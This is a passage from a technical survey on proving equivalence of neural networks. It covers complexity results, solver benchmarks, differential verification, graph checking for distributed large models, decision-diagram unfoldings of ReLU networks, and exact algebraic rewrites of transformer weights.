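No solver can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Proving equivalence means showing that no input makes the networks' outputs differ by more than ε. Such an input is easy to check, but finding one is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

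The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any input to a network N satisfies a given set of linear conditions on N's input and output, which is known to be NP-complete. From N, it constructs a second network N + d, where the term d is at least ε exactly when all the conditions hold. The two networks then differ by at least ε on some input if and only if the original problem has a solution.

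For example, let N(x) = ρ(x) on [0, 1], let the only condition be N(x) ≥ 0.7, and let ε = 0.1. Define

m = ρ(0.7 − N(x) + 0.1)
d = ρ(0.2 − m)

At x = 0.9, the condition holds, with m = 0 and d = 0.2. At x = 0.5, it fails, with m = 0.3 and d = 0. At the boundary, x = 0.7, both m and d are 0.1. With several conditions, m is the largest of the values for the individual conditions, which a few more ReLUs can compute. The second network is therefore only moderately larger than the first, and a fast equivalence checker would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

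Deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is hard, whether equivalence means exactly equal outputs or only the same chosen class. Daniele Mundici showed in 1987 that deciding whether a formula of Łukasiewicz logic always has the value 1 is coNP-complete. Each such formula translates directly into a ReLU network of similar size, so deciding whether two networks are exactly equal is at least as hard. Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class, whatever their scores. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding this is also coNP-complete.

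Finding the smallest equivalent program looks even harder than proving two programs equivalent, because it combines a search over programs with a proof about all inputs. Buchfuhrer and Umans showed in 2011 that deciding whether a Boolean formula has an equivalent of at most a given size is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP and that most complexity theorists expect to be larger than either. Even with an instant equivalence checker, finding the formula to check would then still be hard. The result doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks, which have other operations, and the smallest equivalent of a one-hidden-layer tanh network is easy to find. But it gives little hope for a general method that always finds the shortest program.

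Softmax can make equivalence harder to prove because it uses the exponential function, which most SMT solvers can't handle, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. A softmax at the end of a classifier can be ignored when comparing only the top class, since it never changes which class has the highest score. It matters when comparing the probabilities themselves, or when it is inside an attention head. Teuber and colleagues showed in 2024 that a version of Top-1 equivalence restricted to confident predictions is still coNP-hard, but their argument for an upper bound on the difficulty doesn't carry over to this version. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. That would cover softmax attention on inputs of a fixed length,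 though the theorem gives no bound on running time.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, can be harder than any of these. If the number of steps is fixed, copying the network once per step turns it into an ordinary deep network. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights and clipped linear neurons can simulate any Turing machine, and the same holds for ReLU networks because two ReLUs can make one clipped neuron. Suppose a network simulates a machine and outputs 0 until the machine halts, then 1. If the machine never halts, and only then, this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The simulation needs numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer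 the network has finitely many states, so equivalence is decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to list.

### What solvers manage in practice

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard a particular pair of networks is to compare, so experiments matter. Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran the SMT solver Z3 on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per query. Their smallest networks take ten bits as input and detect whether three or more consecutive bits are 1. They compared eight pairs, each with one network of one hidden layer and one of two, under four standards of equivalence. Of the 32 queries, 15 ended with a counterexample, six ended with a proof of equivalence, eight ran out of time and three ran out of memory. The largest pair proved equivalent had 35 hidden neurons in one network and 30 in the other. If only strings of ten bits count as inputs, running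 both networks on all 1,024 of them would have answered every query almost instantly. The queries were hard for Z3 because the encoding doesn't take advantage of such a small domain.

Counterexamples were much easier to find than proofs. For classifiers of handwritten digits with up to 200 neurons per hidden layer, Z3 found an input that violated the equivalence standard in 19 of 20 queries, each within about two minutes. Z3 took two seconds to show that versions of a car-steering network saved after 30 and 35 rounds of training were not exactly equal, but it could not determine within ten minutes whether their outputs ever differed by 0.5 or more.

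The same study compared networks with identical copies of themselves. Z3 proved a network of 5.6 million parameters equal to its copy in about 25 minutes. But when the researchers changed two of the 7,960 parameters in a small digit classifier, by amounts between 0.000001 and 0.1, every query timed out. When they changed only one parameter, Z3 could still prove ε-equivalence in 30 seconds, but not Top-1 equivalence. Presumably the solver could simplify identical copies without considering the neurons' cases, but could not do so once the weights differed.

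Geometric path enumeration, a 2021 method by Teuber and colleagues, pushes whole sets of inputs through the networks. When some inputs in a set switch a neuron on and others switch it off, the method splits the set in two. After a piece passes through the first network, the method sends the corresponding inputs through the second. Both networks are affine on each final piece, so linear programming can find the largest difference between their outputs. To save work, the method first tries an approximation that needs no splitting, and splits sets only where the approximation is too loose. On nine benchmark pairs, this reduced the total time from about 15 hours to 26 minutes.

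Four of those pairs came from ACAS Xu, a family of small, five-input networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The researchers retrained two of the networks and trained smaller ones to imitate them. Their tool, NNEquiv, proved all four pairs equivalent within 0.05 on selected input regions, in 85 to 327 seconds. The integer-programming tool MILPEquiv did not finish three of them in three hours, although it was faster on most of the digit classifiers, which have 64 inputs.

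### Tracking the difference between similar networks

In many practical cases, one network is a slightly altered copy of the other, for example after rounding or pruning. Differential verification uses this similarity by computing bounds, layer by layer, on the difference between matching neurons' values as well as on each neuron's value.

In the earlier example, separate interval bounds put ρ(x − 0.4) between 0 and 0.6 and ρ(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5. Their difference could then be anything from −0.5 to 0.6, which is too loose to prove ε = 0.2. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by (x − 0.4) − (x − 0.5) = 0.1 for every x. A ReLU can shrink a difference towards zero but can't enlarge it or change its sign, so the difference between the outputs is between 0 and 0.1, which proves the result without considering any cases.

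For two affine layers with inputs h₁ and h₂, the new difference is

W₁(h₁ − h₂) + (W₁ − W₂)h₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

If the two networks' weights are close and their difference at the previous layer was small, every term in the difference at the current layer is small. For two copies of the same network, every term is zero, as a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates. Bounding each network separately instead lets errors build up from layer to layer.

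The tool ReluDiff introduced this method in 2020, and NeuroDiff refined its approximations. How well the method works depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. ReluDiff was fast when the weights had only been shortened from 32 to 16 bits, which changed them by about 0.00009 on average. For retrained networks with an average change of 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out for small values of ε.

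VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues, replaces intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Because the unknowns are shared, x + (1 − x) evaluates to exactly 1. The table shows how many queries each tool proved ε-equivalent. The second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first, in some cases with further training.

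| Tool | Collision avoidance | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | not tested |

In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 collision-avoidance queries and NeuroDiff proved 121. On digit queries, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff 410. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which mostly tests questions about a single network. It found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on the digit networks, but VeryDiff was better at proofs. The digit queries covered only small changes to particular images, so the proofs don't cover most of the input space. VeryDiff may also keep dividing the input region forever without reaching an answer, because its approximations aren't guaranteed to become exact.

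Differential bounds don't help with Top-1 equivalence, because even a small difference can change the order of two nearly tied scores. VeryDiff therefore also offers a weaker standard, which requires both networks to choose the same class only where the first network's softmax confidence is at least δ. If that confidence is at least 0.9, the top score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If no score differs by more than 1 between the networks, this gap shrinks by at most 2, so the top class stays the same.

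This linear condition is exact for two classes. For ten classes, it also includes inputs with a confidence as low as 0.5, so the solver sometimes has to prove more than the standard requires. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. These queries covered larger input regions. Covering larger regions is the main attraction of the weaker standard, since pruning almost always changes some of a classifier's decisions.

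### Checking graphs of models with hundreds of billions of weights

Surprisingly, a tool called Scalify checks the computation graph of Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, in two minutes and 37 seconds. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran it on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, too little to hold the model's weights (*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*).

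Large models run on many chips, so software has to split their matrices and combine the partial results. Mistakes in this step often make the outputs worse without causing a crash. Scalify checks for such mistakes by comparing the computation graph for a single device with the graph for 32 processor cores. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives 70. If one core handles the first two positions and another handles the last two, they get 17 and 53. An operation called all-reduce then adds these results and gives every core the sum, without which each core would continue with only its partial result.

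Scalify records how each value in one graph relates to its counterpart in the other:

1. It cuts both graphs into layers and processes each layer from its inputs to its outputs.
2. It starts with known relations, such as "these pieces together make up that matrix", which it gets from annotations in the compiler.
3. Rules carry the relations through each operation. If two matrices are split along the dimension that a product sums over, each core's result is a partial sum. An all-reduce turns partial sums into the full value.
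4. An e-graph keeps track of which values are equal. If the final outputs match, the graphs are equivalent.
5. If two layers have the same structure as a pair it has already checked, Scalify reuses the result.

Comparing shapes isn't enough to check a change of layout, because two tables can have the same shape but hold their values in a different order. For example, swapping the rows and columns of a table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6), while refilling a table of the same new shape in reading order gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). Scalify gives each dimension a symbolic name, follows the names through both sequences of operations, and works out which rearrangement would make them match.

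When a check fails, Scalify looks for operations it couldn't verify even though it had verified all their inputs, and reports the corresponding lines of source code. Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 bugs from real systems. Scalify detected 17 of them, each in under a minute, and traced ten to the faulty instruction and seven to the faulty function or data structure. The two it missed arose outside the stage that compiles the graph. Scalify also found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks.

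Without cutting up the graph, Scalify ran out of resources even on the version of Llama with 8 billion weights. But the cuts can make it miss equivalences that span several layers, so a failed check doesn't prove there is a bug. A successful check depends on 25 general, handwritten rules and on correct annotations.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks a complete training step, including the calculation of the gradients used to update the weights. It uses Z3, the same solver that timed out after a change to two parameters.

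| | Scalify | TrainVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs compared | running the model on one device and on 32 cores | a training step on one device and on up to 8,192 GPUs |
| Method | rewrite rules and an e-graph | SMT solver |
| Time for the 405-billion-weight Llama | 2 min 37 s | 8 hours |
| Hardware | 6 cores, 16 GB of memory | 32 cores, 1.34 TB of memory |
| Recreated bugs detected | 17 of 19 | 14 of 14 |

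The times aren't directly comparable, since TrainVerify has more to check. (The Scalify paper puts TrainVerify's time for this model at days, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours, and nine for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.)

TrainVerify also divides the graphs into stages, and it shrinks the matrices before calling the solver. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, so the solver only needs to test a tiny matrix. The dimension that the product sums over must keep a length of at least two, because otherwise there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations this regular, the full versions are equivalent if the small ones are. The central step of the proof uses the fact that each input's position is an affine function of the output's position, so the function's values at 0 and 1 in each dimension determine it completely.

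### Why the larger problem is easier

Shrinking a matrix is possible only because neither tool uses the trained weights, and most of the optimisers in the previous section don't use them either. Splitting a product over several chips is correct for every matrix, so the proof can treat the weights as unknowns. But a proof that two particular trained matrices lead to the same answers needs all their numbers.

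The two graphs also have matching intermediate values, so once a tool has shown that the outputs of layer 1 agree, it can check layer 2 without considering how those outputs were computed. Non-linear functions add little difficulty, because equal inputs to the same function give equal outputs. Scalify therefore never has to determine which ReLUs are active or analyze how the exponential function behaves.

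When two networks are trained independently, a neuron in one generally has no exact counterpart in the other. The solver therefore can't split the problem into small pieces and has to consider the combinations of active neurons in both networks together. The solver also finds counterexamples quickly, which suggests that most such pairs differ on some input.

Turning a trained network into a readable program falls between these extremes. A chain of recorded rewrites provides matching values at every step. An analyst who instead proposes a complete program can still use its variables as places to cut, if they can say which neurons the variables correspond to. In the Jane Street puzzle, Alex found such matches by running an ordinary MD5 program and looking for the same values in the network. Matches on a few inputs are only guesses, but a solver could try to prove them one segment at a time.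 These proofs would often depend on which values can reach a segment. For instance, a segment that computes ρ(h) matches a variable h only if h is never negative, which has to follow from the earlier segments.

### Machine-checked rules and AI-written proofs

An error in the checking software or in the rules it applies could invalidate any of these proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq reduces this risk because a small, well-tested program checks every logical step. For example, the proof that ρ(cz) = cρ(z) for positive c has two cases. If z ≥ 0, both sides equal cz, and if z < 0, both equal 0. Once this rule is proved, anyone can apply it to any network without proving it again.

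Several groups have produced proofs of this kind for compilers. Zulkifli and colleagues cite, among others, TensorRight (2025), which automatically verifies rewrite rules from Google's XLA compiler for tensors of any size, and a compiler for the small tensor language ATL (2024) that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Scalify's rules have no such proof, so a mistake in one could make Scalify accept a faulty graph.

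Writing rules and proofs takes a lot of work. Scalify's 25 general rules and its support for various operations take up about 6,500 lines of code, and TrainVerify's developers spent 32 hours rewriting 40 operations in a form the solver could use. AI helps most with this work, because language models can now write long machine-checked proofs. The proof assistant rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model, although a person should still check that the theorem is the intended one. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) also reduces the manual work, by discovering rewrite rules during verification. It compares versions of the same model in different software frameworks, for which a fixed list of rules might not be enough.

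Unless NP equals coNP, some pairs of equivalent networks, like some pairs of equivalent Boolean formulas, have no equivalence proof of reasonable length for an AI or a person to find.

Other pairs may have a short proof that solvers miss. Suppose the difference between two networks is a sum of 50 separate parts, each with its own two neurons. Checking all the combinations takes 2¹⁰⁰ cases, while bounding each part separately takes 50 × 4 = 200. A mathematician or an AI model that notices the separate parts can prove a lemma about one and reuse it, which makes the proof both shorter and quicker to write. This works if the network has such a structure and the bounds for the parts add up to less than ε. The 32 similar periods of the Jane Street network are an obvious candidate, because a programmer put them there. In a trained network, someone would first have to find parts that repeat or separate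 exactly, and the local rules described earlier found few exact regularities of any kind.

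## Unfolding a ReLU network into a decision diagram

For each combination of active and inactive neurons, a ReLU network computes a single affine function. A solver that compares two such networks works through these combinations until it can answer yes or no. We can instead list every combination that can occur, along with its affine function, to get an equivalent program that contains only tests and affine formulas. This program has the shape of a decision tree, which many researchers regard as one of the most readable kinds of model.

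### From neurons to branches

Symbolic execution, a technique from software testing, runs a program on variables instead of numbers and follows every branch. A ReLU network branches implicitly, because ρ(z) is equivalent to "if z ≥ 0, return z, otherwise return 0". *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to translate ReLU networks into ordinary imperative programs. Schlüter and colleagues follow every branch of a network, keeping for each one a list of conditions on the input and an affine function that expresses the current layer's values in terms of the original input.

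1. Start with the identity function and no conditions.
2. At an affine layer, fold the layer into the current function, as with two consecutive affine layers.
3. At a ReLU with input z, split the branch. One copy gets the condition z ≥ 0 and keeps its function. The other gets the condition z < 0, and this neuron's value becomes 0.
4. After the last layer, the current function gives the output for every input that meets the conditions.

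On any branch, z is an affine function of the original input, so every condition is a linear inequality. Each input satisfies the conditions of exactly one complete path.

The network ρ(x − y) + ρ(y − x) has two neurons and therefore four paths:

| x − y ≥ 0? | y − x ≥ 0? | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x = y | (x − y) + (y − x) = 0 |
| yes | no | x > y | x − y |
| no | yes | x < y | y − x |
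| no | no | none | – |

No input reaches the last row. The first row covers only the line x = y, where x − y is also 0, so we can merge it with the second. This leaves "if x ≥ y, return x − y, otherwise return y − x", which is the definition of |x − y|.

Every test refers to the original input, so unfolding also finds dependencies that interval bounds miss. In the earlier example, it finds that ρ(x) + ρ(1 − x) is always 1 on [0, 1].

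The method also works beyond fully connected layers. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) points out that convolution and max-pooling, two common operations in image networks, are piecewise linear too. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the translation to recurrent networks. Smooth activation functions must first be approximated by linear pieces, so the result is no longer exact.

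### Typed Affine Decision Structures

Schlüter and colleagues call their version of the tree a Typed Affine Decision Structure, or TADS. It has linear inequalities at its inner nodes and affine functions at its leaves, and several branches may lead to the same node. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and these numbers determine which structures can be combined.

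Two kinds of rewrite make a TADS smaller without changing its function:

- *Merging equivalent nodes.* If two nodes compute the same function, all edges into one can go to the other instead. The software looks for such pairs heuristically and can miss some.
- *Removing infeasible branches.* If the earlier tests on every path to a node already settle that node's test, the edges can skip it. An SMT solver checks whether they do.

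We can also do arithmetic with these structures. To subtract one from another, we attach a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, and replace each leaf of the copy with the difference between the two affine functions. The two networks that cut x off at 0 and 1 are a convenient example:

| Network | Decision structure |
|---|---|
| ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) | if x ≤ 1: (if x ≥ 0: x, otherwise 0), otherwise 1 |
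| ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) | if x ≥ 0: (if x ≥ 1: 1, otherwise x), otherwise 0 |

Each structure has three leaves, so the difference has nine. Five of them have contradictory conditions, such as x > 1 and x < 0. Three of the others contain 0. The last contains x − 1, but only x = 1 reaches it, so its value is also 0. The two networks are therefore equal on the whole real line.

The difference between two unequal networks shows everywhere they disagree and by how much, while a solver usually returns a single counterexample. For ε-equivalence, Schlüter and colleagues compute ρ(t₁ − t₂ − ε) + ρ(t₂ − t₁ − ε), which is zero wherever the structures t₁ and t₂ differ by at most ε. In the worst case, the size of a difference is the product of the sizes of the two structures.

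A TADS can also represent discontinuous functions, which a ReLU network cannot. It can therefore represent a classifier's final decision, for example by returning 1 if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

### Two networks trained on XOR

Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on the continuous version of XOR. The task fixes the output only at the corners of the unit square, where it should be about 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and about 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The networks had the same architecture but different training settings. Both were much larger than the two-neuron network for |x − y|, because training failed on substantially smaller networks.

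Both networks came close to the required values at the corners, but their outputs differed elsewhere in the square. The TADS for their difference had about twice as many nodes as either network's own TADS, far below the worst case. The networks differed by more than ε = 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square.

When Schlüter and colleagues instead compared classifications, by applying the threshold of 0.5 to both outputs, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed along the boundaries between the two classes, where small differences in the score are enough to change the class.

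These are exact descriptions of two trained networks, which would be hard to compare from their weights. But neither network simplifies to |x − y|, because neither computes it. A person asked to solve the task would probably choose a function with two linear pieces, while training produced functions with many more. Exact unfolding has to reproduce every piece, including those in the middle of the square that no training example required.

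### Different diagrams for the same function

The two structures for cutting off x also show why a TADS is not a canonical form. They compute the same function, and neither contains a redundant test, but their tests come in a different order.

Binary decision diagrams, which represent functions of true-or-false variables, avoid this problem by testing the variables in a fixed order. Once all equivalent nodes are merged and all redundant tests removed, two diagrams with the same order are identical exactly when they compute the same function. In a ReLU network, the tests come from the weights, and a neuron in the second layer gives a different inequality for each combination of active neurons in the first. If the first layer has 20 neurons, a single neuron in the second can produce up to 2²⁰, or about a million, different tests. Any fixed order would have to include all of them, which explains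 the doubly exponential size mentioned earlier. The tests also depend on each other (x > 1 implies x ≥ 0, for example), so even a fixed order would not guarantee a unique smallest diagram.

Without an order, the diagram's size is still exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case, because each neuron can double the number of branches. Merging rarely helps much, since two inequalities or affine functions with trained coefficients are almost never identical.

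### How many linear regions there are

The number of complete paths depends on how many combinations of active neurons occur. For n neurons it is at most 2ⁿ, but it can be far smaller. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows a small network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, in which only 20 of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations occur.

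With a single hidden layer, each neuron's test draws one flat boundary (a line, if there are two inputs) through the input space. A theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky says that n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n. Deeper layers can bend their boundaries, which allows more regions if the input has few dimensions. Serra and colleagues prove that with one input and at least three neurons per layer, the exact maximum is the product of (neurons + 1) over the layers. The table applies these formulas to 60 neurons.

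| Network | Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Three layers of 20 | 1 | 21³ = 9,261 |
| One layer of 60 | 2 | 1,831 |
| One layer of 60 | 784 | 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ |

Trained networks have far fewer regions than the maximum possible for deep networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained networks of several shapes on MNIST digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. The average was about half the square of the number of neurons, which would be 1,800 for 60 neurons. It changed little during training and hardly varied with depth. The networks of Plate, Ganzer and colleagues described earlier, with two inputs and 125 neurons, roughly fit this pattern. They had 6,717 regions on average, and half of 125² is about 7,800.

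But a plane is a tiny part of the space of images. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, and for a network with n neurons and more than n inputs, it is 2ⁿ. If a first layer has 20 neurons with linearly independent weights, all 2²⁰ combinations occur for some real-valued input, so the full tree has about a million branches before the second layer.

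Even counting the branches takes a lot of computation. Serra and colleagues used an integer program to list every region of trained MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons, for pixel values between 0 and 1. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives hardness results for counting regions. It also describes other exact methods, several of which start in one region and move from neighbour to neighbour.

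*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of regions instead of counting them exactly. The method adds random conditions, such as "an odd number of these five neurons is active", each of which rules out about half of the remaining combinations. If it typically takes 12 conditions to rule out every combination, there are probably around 2¹² regions. On networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting.

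The number of regions also limits which networks can be unfolded completely. Monke and colleagues designed their algorithm to save time and memory, but they warn that it may still not scale to more complex networks or data such as images. Removing stable neurons first, with the local rules described earlier, would not shrink a complete tree, because a neuron that never changes state adds no branches.

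### Handwritten digits

The companion paper *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) tests TADS on MNIST. Nolte and colleagues found that direct translation works only for "quite small" MNIST networks, even when it covers just the region around one image, so they also reduced the number of inputs.

The researchers did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. Each component is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. They trained networks with five layers of ten neurons on only the first few components, then built the TADS for a small box around one image.

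| Input to the network | Test accuracy | Nodes in the TADS around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 components | 46% | 51 |
| 6 components | 74% | about 4,600 |
| all 784 pixels | 91% | – |

The 51-node structure described how the two-component network behaves around an image of a 9 that the network classified correctly. It also contained nearby regions where the network's answer was wrong. The researchers picked a point in one of these regions and obtained an almost identical image that the network classified as a 5.

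Restricting the inputs to a box keeps the translation exact within that box, but reducing them to a few components produces a different network. Nolte and colleagues defend this by arguing that neural networks "have no intrinsic merit beyond their predictive accuracy". That is reasonable for someone who needs a network with provable properties and can choose which one to use, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing network. Accuracy recovered to 90% with roughly a tenth of the original dimensions, but that is still far more than six components, and adding four components had already made the structure around an image about 90 times as large.

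### Networks with binary inputs and neurons

Canonical diagrams are possible if all inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, study networks in which each neuron returns 1 if its weighted input is at least 0, and otherwise returns 0. The weights can still be any real numbers. One of their examples returns 1 when

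1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

Checking all eight inputs shows that this holds exactly when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true. The neuron therefore computes a majority vote of the three, and its coefficients have no further effect on its output.

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests the input bits one by one in a fixed order. The bits are the same for every network and don't constrain each other, unlike the inequalities in a TADS. Merging is also much more effective. The statement "an odd number of these 20 inputs are 1", which had 524,288 terms in full disjunctive normal form, needs only 39 test nodes in an OBDD, because after each bit it only matters whether the count so far is odd or even.

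In a neuron's OBDD, paths that have read the same inputs can merge if their weighted sums so far are equal. With n inputs and whole-number weights, the OBDD needs at most on the order of n·W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. High precision makes W large and leaves few equal sums to merge. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that distinguish 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. With weights rounded to two digits, accuracy was 98.6%, but with five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

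A whole network can be compiled by translating each neuron into a Boolean circuit, connecting the circuits, and converting the result into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). SDDs generalise ordered binary decision diagrams and can be exponentially smaller. They are also canonical once the arrangement of the variables is fixed, so two networks can be checked for equivalence by comparing their diagrams. The hard part is compiling the networks into SDDs in the first place.

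Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks for pairs of digits. They trained them with a smooth activation function and then replaced it with the 0-or-1 step, so the diagrams are exact for the binarised networks only. A network for telling 0 from 1, with 98.74% accuracy, became an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two networks for telling 1 from 2, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave much smaller diagrams:

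| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed to change the answer, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| The same, for the most robust image | 27 | 13 |

The third row averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, far too many to run through the network. With an SDD, a program can count the images that lead to a given answer in time proportional to the size of the diagram, and it can compute the average robustness from a series of such counts. Building the diagrams for these counts can take exponential time, however. Most of the possible images look like noise, so the average over test images is more relevant to how the networks handle digits.

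The decision diagram also makes other questions easy to answer, such as how each pixel can influence the network's answer. In the network for 0 and 1, most pixels could influence the answer in only one direction. A block of pixels near the middle had no influence, because they affected only one filter output and the final answer did not depend on it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) cites a later tool, BDD4BNN, that uses decision diagrams for similar quantitative questions.

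### Whether a decision tree is a white box

Schlüter and colleagues call a TADS a white box, since people can follow a decision tree step by step. Some go further and say the translation solves the problem of interpreting networks. Monke and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Caglar Aytekin, which argues that any neural network can be represented as a decision tree. This is true of ReLU networks, but it doesn't make them readable. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) does the reverse, encoding trees with linear tests as neural networks that make exactly the same decisions.

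Monke and colleagues say that trees are easier to interpret "if small enough". A single path can be useful even when the whole tree is enormous, because it gives the exact conditions and formula behind one output. For |x − y|, the path is one comparison and one subtraction. With image inputs, even one path is too long. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 89,610 weights and biases. A path through its tree can have 200 tests with 785 constants each, and the ten output formulas add another 7,850, for a total of 164,850. Some of the tests may be redundant, but before we remove any, the path contains almost twice as many numbers as the network. The path is longer because the network computes its first-layer values once and reuses them, while each second-layer test in the path is written in terms of the pixels.

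The tests also aren't labeled with features a person would look for in a digit, such as a loop or a stroke. A test might be "the weighted sum of these 784 pixels is at least 0.3." A reader can draw the coefficients as an image, but still has to work out what the image shows, and different branches use different images.

Monke and colleagues therefore don't expect people to read the tree directly. They use it to calculate how important each input is for one decision, a region of inputs or a whole dataset. These scores come from the network's own weights, while popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate importance from how the output changes when the inputs change. The two approaches often gave different results, and when the correct answer was known, only the tree-based scores matched it. But the scores don't show the tree's tests, and researchers disagree about what "importance" should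 mean.

Shi and colleagues also learned more by querying their 5,900-node diagram than they could have by reading it. They asked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification of a particular image of a 0, whatever the remaining pixels are, and found that three white pixels were enough. They then kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They concluded that the network had not learned the conceptual difference between the two digits, only which pixels best separated them in the training set.

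## Rewriting a transformer's weights algebraically

Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and we can multiply two matrices into one wherever no non-linear function separates them. Researchers use this to rewrite trained language models into forms that are easier to analyse, and several of these rewrites are exact for every input text. However, we can't unfold a transformer into a finite tree of affine formulas, because softmax and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear.

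### Rewrites that tidy the weights

An attention head has four matrices. Q, K and V turn each residual vector into a shorter query, key and value, typically 64 or 128 numbers long. O turns the weighted average of the values back into a full-length vector. (The earlier description of attention treated O and V as one matrix.) Many models also have biases, and a normalisation step comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the final unembedding matrix, U.

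TransformerLens is a library for studying the internals of language models. It applies the first four rewrites in the table by default when it loads a model, and its *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation gives the reasoning behind each. In the table, n is the residual vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, and cₕ is the value bias of head h.

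| Rewrite | Formula | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm's scale and shift into the next layer | W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W·diag(γ))n + (Wβ + b) | logits |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | replace each written vector r by r − mean(r) | logits, if every reader uses LayerNorm |
| Centre the unembedding | subtract the average row of U from every row | probabilities only |
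| Fold the value biases | new output bias = b + ΣₕOₕcₕ | logits |
| Combine queries and keys | (Qxᵢ)·(Kxₛ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xₛ | logits |
| Combine values and outputs | O(Vxₛ) = (OV)xₛ | logits |

The first rewrite again folds two affine layers into one, since multiplying by γ and adding β is an affine operation. Only LayerNorm's subtraction and division remain.

Centring works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If the residual vector is (4, 1, 1), its mean is 2 and the centred version is (2, −1, −1). LayerNorm turns both into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). RMSNorm would turn the original into (1.63, 0.41, 0.41), so this rewrite would change the function of a model that uses RMSNorm.

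Centring the unembedding shifts all logits by the same amount. Logits of 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0, and softmax gives 67%, 9% and 24% in both cases. The rewrite is therefore exact for probabilities but not for logits. It helps an analyst because a component that raises every logit equally doesn't affect the prediction, and after centring it no longer appears to.

Attention weights add up to one, so averaging a head's value bias over positions returns the same bias. The bias therefore has the same effect wherever the head attends, and all the value biases in a layer can be combined into one vector.

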